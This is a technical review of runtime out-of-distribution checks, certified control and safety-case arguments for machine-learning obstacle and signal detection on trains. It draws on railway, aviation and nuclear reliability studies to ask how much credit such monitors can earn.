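Because the network sees only a small patch of the image, it cannot rely on the surrounding context. DeepLabV3, a standard network that sees much more of the image, often classified obstacles between the rails as railway with high confidence, apparently because it had learned that this area is nearly always railway.

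Brucker and colleagues tested the method on FishyRails, a set of 7,142 railway images they created by pasting in objects from ordinary photographs. The pasted objects counted as unfamiliar. The method separated obstacle pixels from track pixels with an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.817 for DeepLabV3. The researchers also counted an obstacle as located if the centre of the marked area was inside the object's box. By this rule, the method's F1 score, which combines the share of reported obstacles that are real with the share of real obstacles found, was 0.863, compared with 0.535 for DeepLabV3. Widening the patch to 51 pixels lowered the method's F1 score to 0.832.

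A second version generates a picture of the same scene without obstacles and compares the two for differences in meaning. It reached an AUROC of 0.936 but an F1 score of only 0.838. It fails when an obstacle hides most of the track, because the generator cannot reconstruct what is behind it. The first version handles large obstacles but can misclassify sandy ground between the rails as an obstacle, because the training images showed no such ground. Both versions also depend on an accurate track position. If the map is slightly off, the program may examine the grass beside the rails and ignore part of the track.

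Brucker and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which does not bound false alarms. Pasting the obstacles into the images may also make them easier to detect. The team smoothed the edges and adjusted brightness and blur, but a network that processes tiny patches could still react to traces of the editing.

### Checking boxes from a commuter train

*Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues, 2025) used images from a camera on a commuter train in normal service. A program collected boxes that seemed to contain people or trains, and the researchers checked the labels by hand. This gave 8,351 images of people, 8,340 of trains and 5,001 false detections, which contained neither. The researchers treated the false detections as unfamiliar and used them only for testing.

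The network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from it. Each class has a prototype, a typical point in the compressed space, and the network assigns an image to the class with the nearest prototype. The check computes one score from the distances to the prototypes and another from how poorly the network rebuilds the image. It scales both to a common range and uses the larger. An image near the "person" prototype can therefore still get a high score if the network rebuilds it poorly. Developers can also turn the prototypes back into pictures to see what the network has learned. Background scenes, for example, often came out looking like people.

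The score separated real objects from false detections with an AUROC of 88.8%, and the network told people and trains apart with 99.5% accuracy. The researchers set no threshold, so there is no false alarm rate to bound. The method probably worked well because the task was simple. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the network's accuracy was only 48.8%, compared with more than 70% for the other methods.

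Every image in this test came from a detection box, so the experiment gives no evidence about obstacles that the detector overlooked. The check also serves a different purpose from the one in the train example. Rejecting a false "person" prevents unnecessary braking, which improves availability. But if the check rejects a real person and the controller then ignores the box, the check has caused the system to miss that person, which is an error a safety check should prevent.

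### Evidence that a simple program can verify

The German research project KI-LOK developed ways to certify AI components in trains, using a locomotive in a shunting yard as its case study. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) applied certified control, an architecture that Jackson and colleagues proposed for road vehicles in 2021. The network must supply evidence for each result, called a certificate, and a small conventional program accepts the result only if the evidence meets a written specification. If the specification and the program are sound, nobody has to verify the network itself.

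Their specification covers three signs, each showing two half-discs. Only the angle differs: 0° for "stop", 45° for "track free" and 90° for a third sign that also permits passage. The certificate contains the image, the box and the class. The checker then works as follows:

1. It cuts out the box, scales it to a fixed size and converts it to grey.
2. It traces the outlines of the shapes and discards those that are too small or too large.
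3. It fits a line through each remaining shape to measure its angle.
4. It looks for two separate shapes whose areas and angles each differ by no more than 20%.
5. It accepts the detection if their angle is within 18° of the correct angle for the reported class.

This takes about 0.7 milliseconds, less than the network takes to run. The checker tests only whether an image fits the definition, not whether it is familiar, so an unfamiliar image that fits by chance will pass.

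In *Certified control for train sign classification* (2025), Roßbach and Leuschel repeated the test with 45,472 generated images containing 74,935 signs. They pasted a few sign pictures onto video frames from real train journeys and varied the size, blur, noise and brightness. They tried three sizes of YOLOv8.

| Network | Correct detections, before and after the check | Wrong detections, before and after | Correct detections relative to all signs |
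|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 40,563 → 32,902 | 17,440 → 1 | 54% → 44% |
| Small | 49,052 → 39,843 | 3,044 → 1 | 65% → 53% |
| Medium | 41,598 → 37,793 | 10,135 → 0 | 56% → 50% |

The checker removed all but two of the 30,619 wrong detections and 9% to 19% of the correct ones. The last column comes from the raw counts. The paper gives higher figures, such as 66% instead of 44% for the nano network with the checker, because its calculation leaves out misread signs and the correct detections that the checker rejected.

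The medium network's 10,135 wrong detections are not independent, because all the signs come from a few original pictures. If they were independent, the binomial formula would show with 95% confidence that the checker accepts fewer than 0.03% of such errors. Roßbach and Leuschel aim instead to prove that the program implements its specification correctly. They have not yet done this for their prototype, and the proof would also depend on the correctness of the standard image-processing functions that the program calls.

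Certified control is much harder to apply to obstacles because, unlike signs, they can have any shape, and because the checker cannot examine a detection that the network never made. An alternative could be to require the network to prove that the track is clear, for example by tracing two unbroken rails as far as the braking distance. Earlier researchers tried a related method with conventional image processing, treating a break in the rails as an obstacle. According to Brucker and colleagues, it failed on curves because of its assumptions about the shape of the track.

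### Correct detections that the checker rejected

*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) simulates a complete control system that includes the checker. A simulated locomotive drives through a shunting yard while the real network and checker process video images that match its position. The system also has a safety shield, a set of rules that blocks unsafe movements. The shield uses the known signal positions to ignore signals reported anywhere else, and it stops the train if the network finds no signal where there should be one.

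They ran each combination 500 times. A run was unsafe if it led to a situation in which an accident could happen.

| Shield | Checker | Average distance travelled | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 6.4 | 100% |
| No | Yes | 221.2 | 63.2% |
| Yes | No | 247.8 | 82.8% |
| Yes | Yes, except for stop signals | 247.0 | 80.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 216.8 | 63.0% |

The first row shows no unsafe runs only because the train hardly moves. The network often detects stop signals that do not exist, and the train halts at the first one. Both the shield and the checker solve this. But adding the checker to the shield raised the number of unsafe runs from 86 to 185 out of 500, far more than chance could explain.

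Gruteser and colleagues inspected individual runs and found a sequence of events like this:

1. The train approaches a signal that permits it to continue. The network recognises the signal, and the checker accepts the detection.
2. The controller allows the train to pass. The shield is satisfied too, because the network has found a signal in the expected place.
3. Before the train reaches the signal, it changes to "stop".
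4. The network recognises the stop signal correctly.
5. The checker cannot confirm the shapes in the image and rejects the detection.
6. The controller treats the rejected detection as if the network had seen nothing, so the earlier permission remains valid.
7. The shield does not intervene, since it reacts only if the network has not yet found the expected signal. The train passes the stop signal.

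The fourth row of the table supports this explanation. When the checker left stop signals alone, 80.4% of runs were safe, and the remaining difference from 82.8% could easily be due to chance. The checker had particular trouble confirming some genuine stop signals.

The harm came from how the system responded to a rejection. In the train example, a mistaken rejection only causes a delay, because the train brakes, but in the simulation a rejection deleted a warning. A check on obstacle boxes would have the same flaw if the controller treated a rejected "person" as clear track. Designers can avoid this by letting a rejection cancel permission to proceed but never a reason to stop. There would then be more unnecessary stops, because false warnings would remain in force.

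The simulation does not give realistic accident rates. It picked matching images at random from videos instead of showing a continuous journey, and even the best combination that let the train make progress was unsafe in 17% of runs. But the sequence of events does not depend on those details and could occur in any system that discards unconfirmed warnings.

### Evidence on real obstacles

Public railway datasets are growing, but they contain few real obstacles, and most of those are staged. *RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025) provides 12,205 images recorded at a test centre in Görlitz, Germany, with 33,556 annotations of people. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (Bätz, Klasek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the public datasets and adds 2,500 images from varied places. *OSDaR-AR* (2026) adds virtual objects to real recordings, and *SynRailObs*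 (2025) places synthetic obstacles on real railway backgrounds.

| Dataset | Size | Possible obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| RailGoerl24 | 12,205 images | Real people and bicycles in staged scenes at one site |
| OSDaR26 | 15,646 moments, each recorded by several sensors | Real people, vehicles and bicycles, partly in staged scenes |
| RAIL-BENCH | 2,500 images | Real people, vehicles, bicycles and trains, partly in staged scenes |
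| OSDaR-AR | 1,800 images | Virtual person, rock, fallen tree, cow, horse and elephant |

Bätz and colleagues also tested detectors on 500 images from places not in the training set. The best detector had an average precision of 71.2% for people and 15.3% for bicycles. Average precision summarises the share of detections that are correct as the detector finds more of the objects, so it is not a miss rate. Still, the low value for bicycles shows that a detector can perform poorly even on objects it has a class for. The benchmark has no class for rocks, animals or fallen trees.

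The virtual obstacles cover some of these, but OSDaR-AR places six objects in each of only three recorded scenes, for 18 encounters. If a check let no missed obstacle through in 18 independent encounters, the binomial upper bound on the rate at which it does so would still be about 15% at 95% confidence. The OSDaR-AR encounters provide even less evidence because they share three backgrounds and so are not independent.

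Other recordings are harder to obtain or too new to have produced results. *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles* (2026) describes 88 minutes of annotated recordings, which the German infrastructure company DB InfraGO provides on request. The European research project R2DATO released an open dataset in 2026. The project's *D7.6* (2026) states that the railway sector still lacks open, standardised data covering rare, safety-critical events. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* lists a newer detection method, from 2025, that combines a model of normal images with a part trained on labelled obstacles.

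None of the experiments that tested a runtime check measured how often a detector misses a real obstacle on the track while the check accepts its output. FishyRails used pasted objects, the commuter train data contained false detections, and the KI-LOK studies dealt with signs and signals. Developers could already run their checks on the staged recordings of people and bicycles, which at least show real objects instead of pasted ones.

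Ordinary operation could eventually supply further cases. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (2026) reports real-track tests of a system that detects when a train has driven over something. Such a system reacts too late to prevent a collision, but developers could use its detections to choose which recordings to search for obstacles that both the obstacle detector and the runtime check had missed.

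## What a safety case for the check must show

None of the railway experiments measured how often a check fails to flag a missed obstacle on a real track. A developer who wants credit for a check therefore has to argue from indirect evidence, and laws and standards offer little help with this.

### Laws, standards and drafts

In Europe, a binding 2013 regulation gives three ways to show that a railway risk is acceptable. Developers can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, find no code of practice for safety-critical machine learning, and they consider driverless metros too different because their tracks are protected. A human driver could serve as the comparison, but they cite research in which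 drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility. That leaves explicit estimation as the most workable method, which requires a failure rate for every safeguard the estimate relies on, including the check.

The European Union's AI Act is also binding, but its duties for high-risk AI do not apply directly to obstacle detection on main-line trains. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train manufacturer Alstom (2026), describes many railway applications as high-risk under the Act. An obstacle detector could well be one of them, as a safety component. However, Article 2 exempts AI in products under the railway interoperability directive from most of the Act, including the duties on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Article 106 instead obliges the European Commission to take these duties into account when it adopts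 new rules under the directive. They can therefore apply to obstacle detection only through future railway legislation, for which the Act sets no date.

European railway law makes some of CENELEC's standards mandatory by referring to them, although the standards themselves are not laws. EN 50129 requires a safety case, and EN 50716 discourages machine learning in safety functions. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes EN 50716's treatment of AI as abstract, and Thomas and Conrad find no guidance in the standard on certifying AI. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that railways still use AI only where safety does not depend on it.

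Two voluntary standards from outside the railway sector address the problem more directly. ISO 21448, for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a function cannot handle a situation, such as a missed obstacle. Developers who follow it search for such situations and keep looking for them after release. ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and measurements during operation that can reveal a false claim in it. Neither standard sets a detection rate for runtime checks.

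A 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets objectives for applicants, which appear in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025). Applicants should enable the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the range and distribution for which its performance is guaranteed. They should also include OOD detection in the requirements for the learned component, and add another layer of protection if the remaining risk is too high. The concept paper is guidance rather than law, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposed new issue of it as not yet final. The same paper describes AS6983, an industry standard for AI in aircraft, as still forthcoming.

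Even the aviation guidance has a gap that matters for the check. It does not explain how to derive a target for a learned component from a safety objective for the whole aircraft, as Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*.

### Five premises

A safety case that credits the check with preventing collisions needs five premises:

1. The score is high on the inputs where the network makes dangerous errors.
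2. The bound on false alarms holds in operation.
3. Missed detections have an upper limit over the dangerous inputs.
4. The fallback is safe and takes effect in time.
5. The check does not fail together with the network.

Most of the published mathematics supports the bound on false alarms, which by itself prevents no collisions.

### High scores on dangerous errors

The best evidence would be a large set of images in which the network misses a real obstacle, with a count of how many the check rejects. A flight test by the German Aerospace Center shows what a project can achieve without one. Torens and colleagues flew a drone in place of an air taxi and used a network to detect people on the landing site, with mannequins standing in for the people. One monitor compared the drone's altitude, speed, camera angle and position with the written operational design domain (ODD), which covered altitudes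 of 20 to 50 metres and speeds of up to 10 metres per second. Another measured brightness, saturation, entropy and edges in each image, the same four quantities as in the runway experiment.

The team made twelve flights, several of them deliberately outside the ODD, and labelled 587 of the 6,993 images. These contained 684 people.

| | All labelled images | Images inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| People that the network found | 51% | 87% |
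| Detections that were correct | 74% | 96% |

Keeping only images inside the operational design domain (ODD) cut the share of missed people from 49% to 13%. However, this improvement came from simple limits on flight data, not from an OOD score. The size of the improvement also depends on how many flights the team made outside the ODD.

To test the image monitor, Torens and colleagues covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape. The edge measure never exceeded 0.01 in the blurred images and never fell below 0.1 in the unblurred ones, so a threshold between these values would separate them perfectly. The other three measures hardly changed. They do not report how many people the network missed because of the tape, so the test shows that the monitor can recognise one kind of camera fault, but not that it can detect when the network misses people.

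The German railway project safe.trAIn built an example safety case for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. It started from a list of 22 AI-specific safety concerns, such as inaccurate labels and lack of robustness. Experts broke each relevant concern into testable requirements, set thresholds where possible, and chose methods for producing the evidence. Thomas and Conrad describe monitoring during operation, with methods such as OOD detection, as one of the five pillars of the project's safety argument.

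Yet Zeller and Schnitzer report that the project could not show that it had dealt with unreliable behaviour in corner cases. To do so, it would have needed a way to find the corner cases within the ODD and a reliable OOD detector for operation. The project did not address uncertainty in the network's predictions. It also could not show that it had closed the gap between synthetic and real images, which weakens any attempt to replace missing obstacle photographs with generated ones. safe.trAIn therefore finished without evidence that the OOD detection it had planned to rely on was reliable enough.

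More test images would help, but they would still show only obstacles that somebody thought to photograph or generate. Feature collapse could cause the network to miss other obstacles and the out-of-distribution score to fail to flag them.

### False alarms in operation

Developers can support the false alarm bound with a calibration set from the intended lines and a trial in which the check runs silently. Zeller and Schnitzer recommend a similar "shadow mode" for the whole AI function, in which it processes real inputs during normal service without controlling the train. The result applies only while conditions stay similar, so a trial that ends in September provides no evidence about snow, and a new camera can invalidate the result because it can change every score.

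A safety case therefore needs a plan for when the bound fails. Hodge and colleagues describe an update strategy that specifies the immediate response to an alert, how to assess its effect, and how to correct the cause. If an operator raises the threshold to reduce the number of stops, more missed obstacles get through, so the authority should treat the threshold as part of the approved design. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that retraining the network can require changes to the ODD, which are slow and expensive. Meanwhile, the railway might have to restrict driverless operation to the conditions in which the bound still holds.

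Unnecessary stops can also cause harm, for example when passengers fall during emergency braking. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, include both kinds of failure in one estimate of risk. In simplified form, the risk per hour is

$$c_1\, d\, P + c_2\, F$$

where $d$ is the number of dangerous situations per hour, $P$ is the probability that the system fails to respond to one, and $F$ is the number of unnecessary interventions per hour. The costs of the two failures are $c_1$ and $c_2$. A missed obstacle can occur only when there is an obstacle, but an unnecessary stop can occur at any time. If obstacles appear once in 1,000 hours and false alarms once in 100, the train will make ten unnecessary stops for every obstacle it meets. A small harm per stop can then add up to a substantial part of the total risk.

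### A limit on missed obstacles

The formula also gives a target for the network and check together. If the freight train meets an obstacle once in 1,000 hours and the tolerable hazard rate (THR) is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the network may miss the obstacle and the check accept its output in at most one encounter in 10,000. To show this with 95% confidence, developers would need about 30,000 independent encounters without an accepted miss.

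According to Thomas and Conrad, safe.trAIn considers a 1% probability of failure per demand appropriate, meaning one failure in 100 situations that require a response. Developers could demonstrate this with 299 encounters. But if an obstacle appears once in 1,000 hours, this target allows 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which is 100 times the THR and just outside the range for even the lowest safety integrity level. The two targets agree only if obstacles appear once in 100,000 hours. A safety case therefore also needs evidence of how often obstacles appear.

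Pai shows how a system's target relates to its network, using the example of a system that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs on the ground at airports. Under the safety assessment, the learned component may cause at most 4 × 10⁻⁴ missed warnings per flight. An average flight passes two signs, so the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each sign. The component examines 12 images and confirms a sign if enough of them contain a detection.

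The tolerable error per image depends on this rule and on how the errors are related. If errors are independent, the network may miss the sign in 49% of images when one detection is enough, and in about 12% when six are needed. But if the network misses a sign either in all 12 images or in none, the limit is 0.02% under both rules. A train approaching an obstacle also records a series of very similar images, so its developers should count misses per obstacle instead of assuming that errors in different images are independent.

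The largest uncertainty is which obstacles to count. Developers cannot bound how often the check misses arbitrary unfamiliar objects using ordinary images alone, as the impossibility theorems show. An authority could accept a limit on missed detections for a written list of obstacles and treat all others as a remaining risk. This would make the claim testable, but the safety case could credit the check only for obstacles its developers could name, although its main purpose is to catch the others.

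### A fallback that works in time

A correct rejection can come too late. In Pai's example, an aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, the pilot needs three seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second every second. Reacting and stopping take about 66 metres. The system has to detect a sign at no more than 85 metres, so only about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, remain for detection.

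A freight train travelling at 120 km/h takes almost 800 metres to stop, assuming a deceleration of 0.7 metres per second squared. If the check first rejects an image 400 metres before an obstacle, the train will hit the obstacle at about 85 km/h even if it starts braking immediately. This rejection would still count as a success in a test that scores single images. Developers should count a detection only if it leaves enough distance to brake, and should measure the whole delay from camera to brakes. If a remote operator takes ten seconds to understand the situation, the train travels another 333 metres.

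The alarm also has to reach the component that acts on it. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 on which two engines stopped in 2005 because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. One computer calculated the right commands for the pumps but could not transmit them. A separate unit monitored the fuel level and could generate a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that warning unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers may have done this to avoid false alarms. A similar flaw caused the unsafe runs in the railway simulation, where the controller did not stop the train when the check rejected a stop signal.

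In the German Aerospace Center's design, after a rejection the system discards the network's output, disables automatic landing and hands control to a human pilot, who can always see the camera image. The monitors were not yet connected to the autopilot during the flight tests, so the tests provide no evidence about this handover. Torens and colleagues also ask whether the network may resume after a rejection. Allowing it to resume could make the system switch back and forth between network and pilot, but otherwise a single false alarm ends automatic operation for the rest of the flight.

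The same weather affects many trains, so the first snowfall could cause rejections across a whole railway line at once, when there are only enough remote operators for a few trains. Stopping every train is safer than ignoring the alarms, but passengers stranded in the cold or in a tunnel may also be in danger. The safety case has to cover simultaneous rejections, even if the fallback works well for a single train.

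### Why the failure rates do not simply multiply

Suppose the network misses 1% of obstacles and the check, tested separately, accepts 1% of obstacle images. Both fail on one obstacle in 10,000 only if their failures are independent. In general, the rate at which both fail is the network's miss rate multiplied by the share of those misses that the check accepts, and that share can be far above 1%.

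The difference arises because some obstacles are harder than others. In this invented example, the network and check fail independently within each group:

| Obstacles | Share of all obstacles | Network misses | Check accepts | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Hard | 1% | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| All | 100% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.81% |

Both components fail on about 80 times as many obstacles as the simple product suggests. Littlewood and Rushby give the general formula, which comes from earlier work on software:

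$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\, p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two components' overall failure probabilities, and $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ describe how difficult each situation is for them. The covariance is positive if the same situations tend to be difficult for both. Littlewood and Rushby cite experiments in which separately developed programs did not fail independently, although using two programs could still reduce failures considerably.

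Multiplying the network's failure probability by the probability that the check misses the failure assumes that the two are independent. This assumption is especially weak when the check's score is computed from the network's own features, because feature collapse affects both. A separate network does not use those features, but it may have learned from similar images and usually receives the same camera image. Shared hardware could also cause both to fail together. Torens and colleagues ran their network and monitors on one computer and left the independent hardware needed for certification outside the scope of their tests.

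A monitor's effectiveness depends on the network's weaknesses, even if the monitor has a different sensor and uses no machine learning. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, demonstrated this with a simulated car. A neural network drove using camera images, while a conventional monitor used laser measurements to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking. They saved the network at five stages of its training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios. Whenever the car crashed, they replayed the same journey with the monitor's emergency braking enabled for the last two seconds. The table compares the second saved version with the fifth.

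| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

Further training made the network safer on its own, but it removed many of the errors the monitor could catch. The remaining crashes were harder to prevent, so the car with both network and monitor became more dangerous in heavy traffic. An assessor who reused the monitor's old success rate would have expected an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across four traffic conditions, but the actual average was 0.174.

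The figures come from a poorly trained simulated car, in a setup where unnecessary braking by the monitor could not cause crashes. They do not show how common the effect is, but they do show that a check does not always keep its success rate when developers retrain the network.

Developers don't have to show that the network and the check fail independently if they test both together on the same obstacles. But the joint test requires about 30,000 error-free encounters, compared with about 300 for each component when tested separately. The results of Terrosi and colleagues imply that developers would have to repeat the joint test after every change to the network.

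### A second component that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby describe a case in which multiplying probabilities is valid. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main system had about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The second system was hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers could plausibly argue that it had no design faults.

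Call the complex system A and the simple one B. "Perfect" means that B will never fail in the critical way, however long it operates. The argument has four steps:

1. If B is perfect, the combined system cannot fail, because B always responds.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, namely that it fails whenever A fails.
3. The combined system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
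4. B's imperfection is a fixed property of its whole design, so it does not depend on which demand occurs. Once the two probabilities are known, they can be multiplied.

If $p_A$ is the probability that A fails on a demand and $p_B$ is now the probability that B is imperfect, the combined failure probability is at most $p_A p_B$. Calculating this bound doesn't require the covariance because of the worst-case assumption in the second step.

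Assessors do not know either probability exactly, and the same doubt can affect both. If A fails in a test because its developers misunderstood the requirements, B's developers may have made the same mistake. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability $C$ for common causes:

$$P(\text{failure}) \le C + P_A P_B$$

$P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessors' estimates. With $C$ at 10⁻⁵, $P_A$ at 10⁻³ and $P_B$ at 10⁻², the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁵. If both estimates improve to 10⁻⁴, their product falls to 10⁻⁸, but the limit falls only to about 10⁻⁵ because $C$, the term for common causes, is unchanged. A camera shared by the network and its check would belong in $C$.

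A learned OOD check could take the place of B only if it rejected every obstacle image on which the network reports a clear track. If it accepts even one such image in testing, Littlewood and Rushby would require developers to replace it entirely. Once the check is known to be imperfect, $P_B$ is 1 and the check does not lower the bound. Learned checks routinely accept some of the network's errors in testing, so the argument does not apply to them.

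Littlewood and Rushby define perfection as the absence of critical failures, not as agreement with a detailed specification. Proving that the program compares the score with the threshold correctly therefore does not show that the check is perfect.

In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues consider a "quasi-perfect" component instead, but an assessor's beliefs about the two components can still depend on each other. This variant would hardly help a check that accepts a substantial share of errors.

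A simple ODD check is a better candidate for a claim of perfection. A short program can compare the train's speed and position with approved limits, and developers can try to prove it correct. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring the assumptions of the safety case in this way. The claim would have to include the sensors. It would cover only departures from the approved limits, so the check would not protect against a missed obstacle while the train is within them.

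### Networks whose every input can be tested

Safety nets remove the need to estimate where a network might be wrong, because developers test it on every possible input. Christensen and colleagues apply them to two simplified systems that tell pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The correct advice for each situation already exists in a large table, and the networks serve to compress it. The method has four steps:

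1. Divide each input, such as the distance to the other aircraft, into a limited number of values. Together, these form a grid of possible situations.
2. Run the network at every grid point and compare its advice with the table.
3. Store each point where the network is wrong, together with the correct advice, in a smaller table.
4. During flight, round the current situation to the nearest grid point. Use the smaller table if it contains that point, and otherwise use the network.

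The horizontal system has 40 parts with 53,792 grid points each, and the vertical system has nine parts with about four million each. The networks gave the right advice at 99.65% of the points in the horizontal system and 97.77% in the vertical system, and smaller tables corrected the rest. Including these tables, the horizontal system needs about 5 mebibytes of memory and the vertical system about 223, compared with at least 4,096 for a system based only on tables.

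The guarantee covers the grid points, but a real aircraft is usually between them, and the advice for the rounded situation may not be best for the actual one. An earlier version of the method proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for a restricted set of situations. Christensen and colleagues estimate that one part of a complete horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion grid points, more than 20,000 times as many as their simplified version.

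This method cannot be used on camera images, because there are too many possible images to test and no table of correct answers exists for them. Developers could reduce each image to a few numbers, such as the positions of the rails and of any objects between them, and then test every combination. But another network would have to extract those numbers, and it could miss an obstacle and leave it out of the input to the tested part of the system.
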